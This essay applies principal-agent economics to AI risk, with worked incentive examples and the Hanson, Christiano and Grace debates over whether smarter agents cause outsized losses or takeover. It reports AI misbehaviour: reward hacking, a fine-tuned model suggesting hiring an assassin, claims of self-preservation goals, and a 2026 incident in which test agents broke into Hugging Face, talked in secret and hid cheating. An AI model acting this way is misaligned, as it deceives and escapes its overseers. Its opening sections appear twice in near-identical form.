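# Is AI risk an ordinary principal-agent problem, or does a smarter agent make it worse?

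## What a principal-agent problem is, and how an AI system fits the description

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has different interests and does some of the work out of the principal's sight. The principal's interests define success. Examples include managers working for shareholders and sharecroppers working for landlords. Economists have modelled such problems formally since the 1970s. More recently, AI safety researchers have adopted the framework, since an AI system that writes software or makes a purchase for someone also acts on that person's behalf, often faster than the person can follow.

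Writers on AI risk disagree about how far the comparison goes. Some hold that advanced AI extends a familiar problem and should bring limited losses, like those people already accept when they hire a manager. Others hold that an agent much more capable than its principal changes the size of the failure, or even its kind. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from the word "smarter", which covers several abilities that affect the principal in quite different ways.

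### Hidden action, hidden information and the cost of delegating

A patient goes to a physician because the physician knows more than she does. For the same reason she cannot check whether he examined her as carefully as he could have, or whether he chose the treatment that suits her best. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, used this relation as a leading example and separated two problems that agents in general can pose. Hidden action is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe, such as how closely the physician reads a scan. Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as that a cheaper drug would work as well. In the case of hidden information the patient may see exactly what the physician prescribes and still be unable to tell whether it was the right prescription. (Economists often use two terms from insurance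 for the pair, moral hazard and adverse selection.)

Hidden action causes trouble only when the result depends partly on luck. If careful treatment always led to recovery, a patient could judge her doctor's care by her own health. But some patients recover under careless doctors and others die under careful ones, so the outcome is weak evidence of the doctor's effort.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves some decision-making authority. It divides the total cost of this relationship, called the agency cost, into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and control the agent, which includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspections. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal,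 or that she will be compensated if it does. The residual loss is what the principal still loses, after all the monitoring and bonding worth paying for, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve her best.

Agency costs are measured against a perfectly faithful agent who needs no monitoring. Nobody can hire such an agent, so a positive agency cost doesn't show that the principal should have done the work herself. Jensen and Meckling also considered the problem very general, arising at every level of management, in universities and unions, and in any cooperative effort, including the co-authoring of their own paper.

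A narrower quantity, the agency rent, matters a good deal in the debate about AI. It is what the agent gains above the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot fully observe or replace the agent.

### A worked example

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the agent works, it bears a cost of 10 and the project succeeds with probability 0.8. If it shirks, it bears no cost and the project succeeds with probability 0.4. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded. She can pay for success but cannot fine the agent for failure, and the agent will take any job that leaves it no worse off than before.

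If the principal pays the agent *w* for success, working brings the agent 0.8*w* − 10 on average, and shirking brings it 0.4*w*. The agent works only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, so *w* must be at least 25. At 25, the agent expects to receive 0.8 × 25 = 20. Since the work costs it 10, the other 10 is rent. The principal expects to earn 80 from the project, pay the agent 20 and keep 60.

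| Arrangement | Chance of success | Expected pay | Agent's net gain | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal observes effort and pays 10 for it | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Principal sees only the result and pays 25 for success | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Principal pays nothing and the agent shirks | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Imperfect observation costs the principal 10. She still gains by delegating, and she gains more by paying the rent than by refusing.

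This result depends largely on the ban on fines. The example is a simple case of a model in Carroll (2021), *Contract Theory*, for agents with limited liability, which here means that the principal can take nothing back from them. Suppose instead that the agent posts a deposit of 10, which it forfeits on failure, and the principal pays it 15 for success. Working now brings it 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 − 10, which is zero. Shirking brings it 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10, also zero. The agent is just willing to work and earns no rent, and the principal keeps 70 even though she still cannot observe its effort. (This assumes the agent does not mind risk. One that does would want extra pay for bearing it.) The deposit is bonding in Jensen and Meckling's sense. The other way to remove the rent is inspection. If the principal could verify effort for a fee of 4, she would pay the fee, pay 10 for the work and keep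 66.

Competition between agents does not always remove the rent. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for 20 per success. At that price it would net 6 by working and 8 by shirking, so it would shirk, and the principal would keep only 32. She should reject the cheaper bid. The rent survives underbidding here because the agent has nothing to forfeit. An agent with money could buy the job in advance, and competition would then reduce the rent. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020), a review of the economics posted on the online forum LessWrong, originally claimed that AI agents will extract rents. A reader, Wei Dai, asked in the comments why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent if agents can underbid each other. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had overstated the point and changed "will" to "could".

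The principal can also bear an agency cost when the agent earns no rent. If success is worth 40 instead of 100, paying for effort leaves the principal 32 − 20 = 12, while paying nothing leaves her 16, so she lets the agent shirk. With perfect observation she would have kept 22, so she loses 6, and the agent gains none of it. This 6 is residual loss, whereas the extra 10 in the original example counts as a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's broad sense, because she spends it on a pay scheme that induces the decision she wants. A small rent is therefore poor evidence of a small loss, and Carlier and Davidson warn that rents are too narrow a measure for the harms people fear from AI.

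### Principals, pay and conflict when the agent is an AI system

An AI system usually has several principals at once. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, names three for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also counts people who are affected by a system but don't build, sell or use it. Arrow set a precedent for this by treating society as the principal and a polluting firm as its agent, even though society never hired the firm.

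The same behaviour can serve one principal but not another. Many AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, point out that a system trained to maximise its developer's profit then has an incentive to give needlessly long answers, which serve the company but not the customer. Anyone measuring misalignment, the difference between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants, must therefore first specify the principal. The principal can also be another AI system. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the framework to large language models (systems that learn from text to predict the next word) when they delegate to one another, as well as to people who delegate to them.

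Hidden action and hidden information both apply to AI systems with little change. Zhang and colleagues note that much of an AI agent's work, such as changes to background files, is invisible to the client, and that scores on standard tests don't reliably predict how well a system will do on a real job. Unlike an employer, a developer can record every step its system takes and read every number inside it. But as LaCroix observes, a neural network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of parameters, and people find it hard to trace how a given input leads to a given output. The developer, as principal, therefore has access to the information but not in a useful form.

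The wage is harder to translate, and I doubt that any single substitute will do.

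## What a principal-agent problem is, and how an AI system fits the description

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has different interests and does part of the work out of the principal's sight. The principal's interests are the measure of success. Managers act as agents for shareholders, and sharecroppers for landlords. Economists have modelled this relationship formally since the 1970s. More recently, AI safety researchers have adopted the framework, because an AI system that writes software or makes a purchase for someone also acts on that person's behalf, often faster than the person can follow.

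People disagree about how far the comparison goes. Some hold that advanced AI extends a familiar problem and should bring limited losses, like those people already accept when they hire a manager. Others hold that an agent much more capable than its principal changes the size of the failure, or even its kind. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "smarter", which covers several abilities that affect the principal in quite different ways.

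### Hidden action, hidden information and the cost of delegating

A patient goes to a physician because the physician knows more than she does. For the same reason she cannot check whether he examined her as carefully as he could have, or whether he chose the treatment that suits her best. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, used this relation as a leading example and separated two problems that agents in general can pose. Hidden action is something the agent does that the principal cannot observe, such as how closely the physician reads a scan. Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as that a cheaper drug would work as well. With hidden information, the patient may see exactly what the physician prescribes and still be unable to tell whether it was the right prescription. (Economists often use two terms from insurance for the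 pair, moral hazard and adverse selection.)

Hidden action causes trouble only when luck partly affects the result. If careful treatment always led to recovery, the patient could judge her doctor's care by her own health. But patients sometimes recover despite careless treatment or die even when the doctor was careful, so the outcome is weak evidence of the doctor's effort.

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves some decision-making authority. They divided the total cost of this relationship, the agency cost, into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and control the agent, including through budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as inspections. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm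 the principal, or to ensure that she receives compensation if it does. The residual loss is what the principal still loses, after all the monitoring and bonding worth paying for, because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve her best.

Agency costs are measured against a perfectly faithful agent who needs no watching, and nobody can hire one. A positive agency cost therefore doesn't show that the principal should have done the work herself. Jensen and Meckling also saw the problem at every level of management, in universities and unions, and in any cooperative effort, including the co-authoring of their own paper.

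Agency rent is important in the debate about AI. It is what an agent gains beyond the minimum it would have accepted, because the principal cannot fully observe or replace the agent.

### A worked example

Suppose a project is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can work, at a cost to itself of 10, and succeed with probability 0.8, or shirk at no cost and succeed with probability 0.4. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded. She can pay for success but cannot fine the agent for failure, and the agent will take any job that leaves it no worse off.

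If the pay for success is *w*, working brings the agent 0.8*w* − 10 on average, and shirking brings it 0.4*w*. The agent works only if working brings at least as much as shirking, so *w* must be at least 25. At a pay of 25, the agent expects to receive 0.8 × 25 = 20. Since the work costs it 10, the other 10 is rent. The principal expects 80 from the project, pays out 20 and keeps 60.

| Arrangement | Chance of success | Expected pay | Agent's net gain | Principal keeps |
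|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal observes effort and pays 10 for it | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Principal sees only the result and pays 25 for success | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Principal pays nothing and the agent shirks | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The principal loses 10 because she can't observe the agent perfectly. She still gains by delegating, and she gains more by paying the rent than by refusing.

This result depends largely on the ban on fines. The example is a small case of Carroll's (2021) model, in *Contract Theory*, of agents with limited liability, which here means that the principal can take nothing back from them. Suppose instead that the agent posts a deposit of 10, which it forfeits on failure, and the principal pays it 15 for success. Working now brings the agent 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 − 10, which is zero. Shirking brings it 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10, also zero. The agent is just willing to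 work and earns no rent, and the principal keeps 70 although she still cannot see the effort. (This assumes the agent does not mind risk. A risk-averse agent would want extra pay for bearing it.) The deposit is bonding in Jensen and Meckling's sense. The principal could also remove the rent through inspection. If she could verify effort for a fee of 4, she would pay the fee, pay 10 for the work and keep 66.

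Competition between agents does not necessarily remove their rents. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for 20 per success. At that price it would net 6 by working and 8 by shirking, so it would shirk, and the principal would keep only 32. She should therefore reject the lower bid. In the comments on Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), a review of the economics on the online forum LessWrong, a reader named Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent if agents can underbid each other. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had overstated the point, and now claimed only that AI agents *could* get some rents. In the example, the rent survives underbidding because the agent has nothing to forfeit. An agent with money could pay for the job in advance, and competition would then reduce the rent.

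The principal can also bear an agency cost when the agent earns no rent. If success is worth 40 instead of 100, paying for effort leaves the principal 32 − 20 = 12, while paying nothing leaves her 16, so she lets the agent shirk. With perfect observation she would have kept 22, so she loses 6, and nobody gains it. This is residual loss, whereas the extra 10 in the original example counts as monitoring in the broad sense, because it pays for a scheme that induces the decision she wants. A small rent is thus poor evidence of a small loss, and Carlier and Davidson themselves warn that rents are too narrow a measure for the harms people fear from AI.

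### Principals, pay and conflict when the agent is an AI system

An AI system usually has several principals at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three for Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also counts people who don't build, sell or use a system but are affected by it. Arrow set a precedent for this by treating society as the principal and a polluter as its agent, though society never hired the polluter.

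The same behaviour can serve one principal and fail another. Many AI companies charge by the token, a short fragment of text. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* that a system trained to maximise its developer's profit then has an incentive to give needlessly long answers, which serves the company at the customer's expense. Misalignment is the difference between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants, so measuring it requires specifying the principal first. The principal need not be human. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the framework to people who delegate to large language models (systems that learn from text to predict the next word) and to models that delegate to one another.

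Hidden action and hidden information carry over to AI systems largely unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note that much of an AI agent's work, such as changes to background files, is invisible to the client, and that scores on standard tests don't reliably predict how well a system will do on a real job. A developer can record every step its system takes and read every number inside it, which no employer can do with an employee, but may still not know what the system is doing. LaCroix observes that a neural network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of parameters, and that people find it hard to trace how a given input leads to a given output.

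The wage is harder to match to something in an AI system. Its closest counterpart is the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a system's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like performance pay, the reward depends on something the developer can measure. But an employee who receives a bonus keeps the same motives, whereas training changes the system's dispositions, and the system need not pursue reward at all once it is in use.

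Clients come back to an AI system that did well, so continued use resembles a reputation, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to discipline AI agents as it does human ones. This assumes that the system's behaviour responds to the prospect of future work. Carlier and Davidson suggest treating computing power as the wage, because an AI system needs it to run and could put any surplus to purposes of its own. Zhang and colleagues instead treat computing power as the cost of effort. Both can hold if the computing power used for the client's task is the cost and whatever the system can divert is the rent, meaning pay above the least it would have accepted. But AI systems do not ordinarily turn jobs down, so that minimum has no obvious value, and some systems shut down after each task and could not save a rent.

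The most contested part of applying the principal-agent framework to AI is what counts as a conflict of interest for a trained system. On LaCroix's account, human agents bring their own interests to a job, whereas an AI system has no inherent values, only an objective that people programmed. Conflict arises because nobody can specify that objective completely and correctly. LaCroix's example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but developers can't observe future crime, so they use past arrests as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. Arrests largely reflect where the police already patrol. The system sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, they make more arrests there, and the new data confirm the old pattern.

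Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, also trace the difficulty to an objective that cannot cover every case, which they compare to an incomplete contract, but they add that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. They cite a language model that developers had trained further to write insecure code. It did so, but it also suggested hiring an assassin when a user complained of trouble with a spouse, which no one had programmed it to do. The case suggests that people can write the training objective without settling what the system will pursue. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* goes further, arguing that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation. Hadfield and Koh are more cautious, and point to recent work that disputes whether these models have stable preferences.

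A modest definition avoids most of this difficulty. A conflict exists when a system's behaviour reliably favours outcomes that its principal would not choose, whatever goes on inside it. This definition excludes honest mistakes. If a faithful system misreads a date and books the wrong flight, it costs its principal money, but more incentive or loyalty would not have prevented the mistake. LaCroix uses a broader definition, under which a gap in information is sufficient on its own.

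Developers can also try to shape the agent's motives directly, which few employers can do. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Anthropic uses the document in training.

### Five things "smarter" can mean

The division into five abilities below is this report's own, and an agent can have one ability without the others. For example, a chess program outplays every human but cannot stop its owner from switching it off. An official with a monopoly on permits may be very hard to remove even if they are not very intelligent.

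A more productive agent achieves more with the same effort, or the same with less. If the cost of working in the example falls from 10 to 5, the necessary pay drops to 12.5, the rent drops to 5, and the principal keeps 70. If instead both chances of success rise by 0.1, because the agent is good enough to do fairly well even when it shirks, the rent rises to 12.5 and the principal keeps 67.5. The principal is better off in both cases, although the rent falls in the first and rises in the second.

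The agent can be better informed than the principal. Suppose half of all jobs cost the agent 5 and half cost it 10, and only the agent knows which are which. The principal does best to pay 25 every time, since at 12.5 the agent would shirk the hard jobs. The agent then nets 15 on an easy job, compared with 5 if the principal had known the job was easy. The agent may also know things about the principal, such as when she is likely to check.

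Being better at gaming a proxy is a different skill. Gaming means raising the proxy without serving the principal, and AI researchers call it reward hacking when it happens in training. Let the principal pay for apparent success, and let the agent spend 4 on making the project look successful 80 percent of the time, while the true chance stays at 0.4. The agent nets 16, more than honest work would bring. The principal receives 40, pays out 20 and keeps 20, half of what she would have had if she had offered no incentive at all. (Economists study a milder form, in which the agent merely neglects whatever the pay scheme leaves out, in what they call the multitask model.)

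An agent may also find actions the principal never considered. This unawareness differs from gaming, which a principal may expect but fail to catch, as when employees pad their expenses. Some new actions are harmless or better. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that discovers a more efficient programming language for the job. In a worse case, described by Carroll, the principal pays only for the best of several possible results, and the agent has a slightly easier way to reach that result just as often while producing nothing the rest of the time. Carroll also shows that a principal who knows only some of the agent's options, and who judges each contract by its worst possible outcome, can do no better than to offer a fixed share of the output. That principal suspects the agent has other options, and the worst result she faces is zero output. But an action nobody foresaw can also have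 other kinds of results, such as damage to something the contract never mentioned.

Last, an agent may be able to resist enforcement, meaning attempts by courts, owners, rivals or the state to punish, stop or replace it. This ability is closer to strength than to cleverness, though cleverness can help an agent acquire it. The promise of 25 for success works only if the principal can withhold the money after a failure. If the agent can take its 25 either way, it has no reason to work, and she keeps 15. If it can take the proceeds as well, she keeps nothing. Carlier and Davidson point out that most economic models of agency assume that someone enforces the contract. They find this assumption implausible if human institutions are too weak to punish an AI agent, but plausible if AI systems are about as smart as people or if powerful AI systems do the enforcing.

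## The case that AI agents pose an ordinary agency problem

The economist Robin Hanson argues that greater intelligence does not by itself make an agent more costly to employ. He made the case in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a blog post about a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, AI systems pursue measurable proxies so effectively that people gradually lose control of their society. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency failure, and he knew of nothing in the academic work on agency that supported it.

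### Losses in proportion to value

Hanson starts from the ordinary costs of delegation. A principal has to pay any agent that uses real resources, including an AI system. (If AI systems could save their earnings, they might eventually own most of the world's capital, but he treats that as an older, separate worry.) The agent may also earn rents, and even without rents the principal may get less of what she wants. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. People who do twice as much through their agents would get about twice the value and lose about twice as much to agency failures. More capable AI systems would then leave both sides better off.

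The worked example shows this. If the project's value and the cost of working both double, to 200 and 20, the pay for success must rise from 25 to 50. The agent's rent doubles to 20, and the principal keeps 120 instead of 60. If only the value doubles, the necessary pay stays at 25 and the principal keeps 140.

Let *V* be what the principal would keep with a perfectly faithful agent and *L* the agency cost, so she keeps *V* − *L*. If *L* is a fixed share of *V* (one seventh in the example when value and cost double together), she gains whenever *V* grows. She ends up worse off only if *L* grows by more than *V* does, and delegation ruins her only if *L* exceeds *V*. Christiano's scenario requires losses of that kind, and proportional scaling doesn't produce them. But Hanson assumes this scaling as a default and doesn't derive it, so a good reason to expect faster-growing losses would replace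 it.

Hanson wrote that economists have not found smarter agents to be more problematic, all else equal. They have found that delegation tends to go worse when neither the principal nor rival agents can see much of what the agent knows and does, and when luck or poor measurement makes results a weaker guide to effort. It also tends to go worse when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, when few other agents could do the job, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. Hanson also lists the principal's power to threaten extreme outcomes as something that makes delegation harder, but this may be a slip, since in the worked example a principal who could make the agent forfeit a deposit had less trouble.

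All else may not be equal, though, because a smarter agent may be better at hiding what it does or at coordinating with other agents, and both are on Hanson's list. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), in the *Breakthrough Journal*, the agents communicated secretly over message boards and covered up cheating. Hanson could fairly answer that the trouble was concealment and coordination, which a principal can work on directly, for example by cutting the channels between agents. His list would still be correct, but it would do little to reassure a principal whose agents get better at both as they get smarter.

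### Rational agents and rational principals

Economists usually model the agent as perfectly rational, meaning that it reasons correctly in every possible situation. Hanson equates this with infinite intelligence. If intelligence made agents ruinous, these models should produce large losses, but they typically produce modest rents and losses.

Christiano replied in the comments under Hanson's post that the same models make the principal infinitely smart as well. They describe two equally good reasoners with different information, not a person supervising a far more capable machine. Another commenter added that a rational principal can always refuse to hand over any control, so in the standard models delegation never leaves her worse off than refusing would. The models therefore exclude the harm in question by assumption.

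In the earlier gaming example, the principal who paid 25 for apparent success kept only 20. A principal who foresees the gaming knows that no such bonus will buy real work, so she offers none and keeps 40. The agent is equally clever in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the principal can anticipate. The less perceptive principal still keeps something, because no loss in the example can exceed the project's value.

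Christiano also thought most researchers in the area would fit an intelligence gap into the existing theory by treating a more intelligent agent as a better-informed one. Much of what economists model as hidden information is something the principal could in theory deduce from what she already knows. A chess amateur, for example, sees the same board as a grandmaster but doesn't know the best move. If this view is right, models adapted to a principal of limited ability should show losses like those from hidden information.

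Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause agency problems, such as information about the agent's ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents should have much more of this information, and he thought human experience does not suggest that smarter people make worse agents.

For many jobs, however, a wider gap in skill makes the agent's effort harder to judge. A client who can't program can't tell whether a piece of software took an hour's work or a week's. The example of easy and hard jobs gives a rough idea of the loss. A principal who can tell the jobs apart keeps 70 on an easy one and 60 on a hard one, an average of 65. If she can't tell them apart, she keeps 60 on both. The gap in understanding therefore creates a loss, as Christiano expected, but in this example the loss is only 5, which is modest, as Hanson would predict.

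Hanson also made the stronger claim that economists already have some models that pair a perfectly rational agent with a boundedly rational principal, one with limited ability to work out the consequences of what she knows. Those models, he said, don't show huge added rents. He challenged Christiano to offer a concrete model in which relative intelligence creates large agency problems.

Another reader found this result counterintuitive and asked which models Hanson meant. Hanson responded with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". The reader replied that they had already searched Google Scholar and the five review papers cited in the post, and had found no such models. Hanson then sent a narrower search and links to three papers. The reader reported that in all three, either the agent alone or both parties equally had limited reasoning, so none had a limited principal facing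 a perfectly rational agent.

One unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such models exist, but without an example, Hanson's claim that losses stay modest when the principal is the weaker reasoner has no visible support. Christiano offered no model of large losses either, so the exchange didn't settle how large the losses would be.

### The young monarch and the burden of argument

Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom and is plainly less able than they are. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or when the pool of candidates becomes more capable. He finds it even less obvious that the child does as badly as possible when the agents are as smart as possible, and he suspects the opposite.

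The example is a persuasive argument for preferring a competent agent. A bad treasurer can lose a fortune without being disloyal, and most people in the child's position would rather have a good one. The example is less informative about conflicts of interest, because the child does not supervise the treasurer alone. Other ministers watch him, soldiers obey the crown, and if he steals, he has to spend the money where the law can reach him. These protections can fail, and regents have sometimes pushed aside the children they served. But when the protections work, the child benefits from supervision by adults about as clever as the treasurer. The comparison therefore supports Hanson most clearly if AI agents also have capable overseers.

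Christiano objected to the example on different grounds, arguing that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. The child would then have to defer more and more to its own advisers, because competition between the kingdoms would have become too complicated for a child to follow. Hanson again asked for a model, this time one in which two competitors both end up worse off when the pool of agents they choose from improves.

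In a contest over a fixed prize, better play by both sides cancels out, and both have paid for it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes this point about AI in general in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence lawyers and nothing changes. Similarly, two kingdoms that each hire a brilliant general may gain no advantage over each other and lose the money they spend on salaries. But this only shows that rivals can gain nothing from better agents. Christiano makes the larger claim that the children lose influence over their own kingdoms, which requires the advisers to want something the children don't.

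Hanson saw ordinary agency losses as the natural starting point, so he put the burden of argument on those who think the relation between humans and AI is radically different. He noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent". The number is less impressive if nearly all of those papers are about principals who reason as well as their agents, since we would learn nothing from them about a principal who can't.

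Critics raised a similar doubt about institutions. One commenter pointed out that agents betray their principals all the time in politics, sometimes disastrously, and that purely economic work assumes institutions strong enough to detect and deter bad behaviour. Hanson replied that scholars of law, sociology and political science use agency theory too, and that a few historical betrayals don't show that losses are larger when agents are smarter. Another commenter guessed that the literature assumes norms, laws and institutions that constrain both parties. Hanson denied this, saying it usually does not model norms and laws.

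Another reply, apparently Hanson's own, dismissed such objections as generic excuses, because a critic can always find some combination of assumptions that nobody has studied. That complaint is reasonable when objections are picked at random, but it is weaker here because people worried about AI specifically have in mind a principal much less able than her agent.

### Firms as superhuman agents

The monarch is imaginary, but people already live among agents that outperform any individual. A large company designs aircraft or chips that no single engineer could design, and it pursues profit whether or not that serves everyone it deals with. Grace uses this fact against the usual argument that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe. She restates the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system":

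1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour pays.
2. Its goals will probably be very bad for humanity if it pursues them to the end, because nobody knows how to specify human goals fully or how to instil them reliably. A company that only maximises revenue may be useful for a while and then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society.
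3. Corporations are more capable than individuals, so they will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Grace says that companies do cause real problems of this kind, but people don't generally think companies will end humanity. She anticipates the reply that companies contain humans who can restrain them, or that companies are not smart or coherent enough to take over. She responds that the argument about AI must then include these conditions and show that they hold for companies but not for AI systems.

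Grace also doubts that intelligence is the decisive advantage in a struggle for control. Money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness help too, and an AI system may lack them. Elephants, for example, are smarter than gnats but do not control them. She also cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Such comparisons can't settle much about agents far outside the human range. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

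Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein responded to her challenge in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They argue that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity as a whole, because it consists of a relatively small number of people whose interests only partly overlap and who lose a lot of effort to coordination. AI systems don't have this limit, in their view, because people will keep building more capable ones to reach goals that humans can't reach themselves. They grant that economic incentives might lead to very bad outcomes in the long run even without AI, but expect this to happen far more slowly than AI improves, if it happens at all.

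*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated entry in the Arbital encyclopedia, gives a more detailed reply. It seems to be by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The entry distinguishes tasks that many people can share from tasks that they can't. Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers because the work divides into thousands of parts. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to play the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of opponents in a chess game billed as Kasparov versus the World.

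The Arbital entry suggests that company strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design. If so, a company is often worse at strategy than its cleverest employee. It can't think faster than its staff, and outsiders can often see a better plan than the one it is following. It also operates among governments, rival firms and trading partners that run at the same speed, are at least as clever, and can punish its managers personally. Even if a company gained from murdering a rival's chief executive, some of the benefit would go to people other than those who took the greatest legal risks. The imagined AI system differs in all of these respects. It could run faster, improve its own methods of thinking, and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

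AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies to companies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are superior in speed, in quality of thinking, or collectively, through many members working together. Companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for groups far more powerful than any that exist.

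These replies meet Grace's demand, since they describe conditions that restrain firms but might not restrain AI systems. Many of these conditions are also familiar from the economics of agency. A firm's staff can see what it does and may refuse to take part, coordinating its members takes time and effort, and rivals can often replace it. So the record of firms is good evidence that agents much more capable than an individual can be tolerable when those conditions hold. The comparison can't establish whether they hold for AI systems, which is a factual question. For instance, the claim that copies of an AI system would cooperate perfectly is a prediction about future systems, and someone who doubts it has less reason to reject the comparison.

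The comparison with corporations can also alarm people. In *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles says that some people who see corporations as misaligned superintelligences conclude that society should control corporations much more tightly or abolish them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to her choice of example because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the greatest risks come from the most powerful organisations, governments are the better test, and their record of war and repression is much less reassuring than that of companies.

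### Competition and control

By 2023, Hanson relied more on competition when he restated his position in a post that Liron Shapira quotes at length in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He wrote that large organisations are in effect superintelligences compared with individual humans, and that they are hard to control, but competition between them keeps the problem tolerable. He expected the same of businesses run by AI systems, even if the economy doubled every few months and humans were slower and less competent than the machines. He thought an AI-run business would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humans as a whole would do fine as long as each business made up only a small part of the world. In an older essay, he had argued that people should care more about whether powerful machines obey the law than about whether they share human values.

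This version of the argument allows for larger individual failures than the 2019 version. A principal may lose everything to its agent, and the argument relies on such coups being local and unconnected to conclude that humanity is safe. Hanson mainly argues against the opposite scenario, in which one small AI project suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He thinks the project would have to keep its key innovation from everyone else while it grows, and solve enormous problems of internal coordination. He adds that history contains no case of one tiny part of the world suddenly exterminating the rest.

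Shapira accepts that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent but expects AI systems to exceed them by so much that we can learn very little from experience with organisations. A commenter under his essay, apparently Hanson, objects that the system becomes overwhelmingly intelligent only after it grows, so its intelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and stop the growth at the start. This is a good objection. Another commenter answers it by pointing to the owners' limitations, writing that developers in 2023 had no reliable measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic cut-off to halt training when a system acquired them.

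However, an AI coup need not involve a sudden leap by one project. Hanson had already compared AI coups with human ones in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022). A commenter on the essay's LessWrong linkpost objected that Christiano and many others expect gradual progress and still fear AI coups, so an argument against sudden leaps does not address their concern. If many AI systems gradually took over the work of companies and armies and then acted together, the losses would no longer be scattered, and Hanson's reassurance would fail even though no single project had outgrown the world.

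Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor seem to take a similar view of control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical response from the AI Futures Project, they hold that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk. Employers rely on much the same principle. A bank does not need its cashiers to love the bank, because it counts the money every evening and limits what each cashier can take. On their critics' account, Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, so they do not expect to have to control an agent vastly more capable than its principal. Hanson grants that AI may become that capable and still expects ordinary restraints to work, so evidence of very capable AI would count against their position more than against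 his.

The *Breakthrough Journal* essay applies the ordinary view to the incidents of 2026. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the plausible remedies are less sweeping. They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, though they think software can do terrible damage without it. Volition matters little to an agency problem, since a conflict of interest depends only on what the system reliably does.

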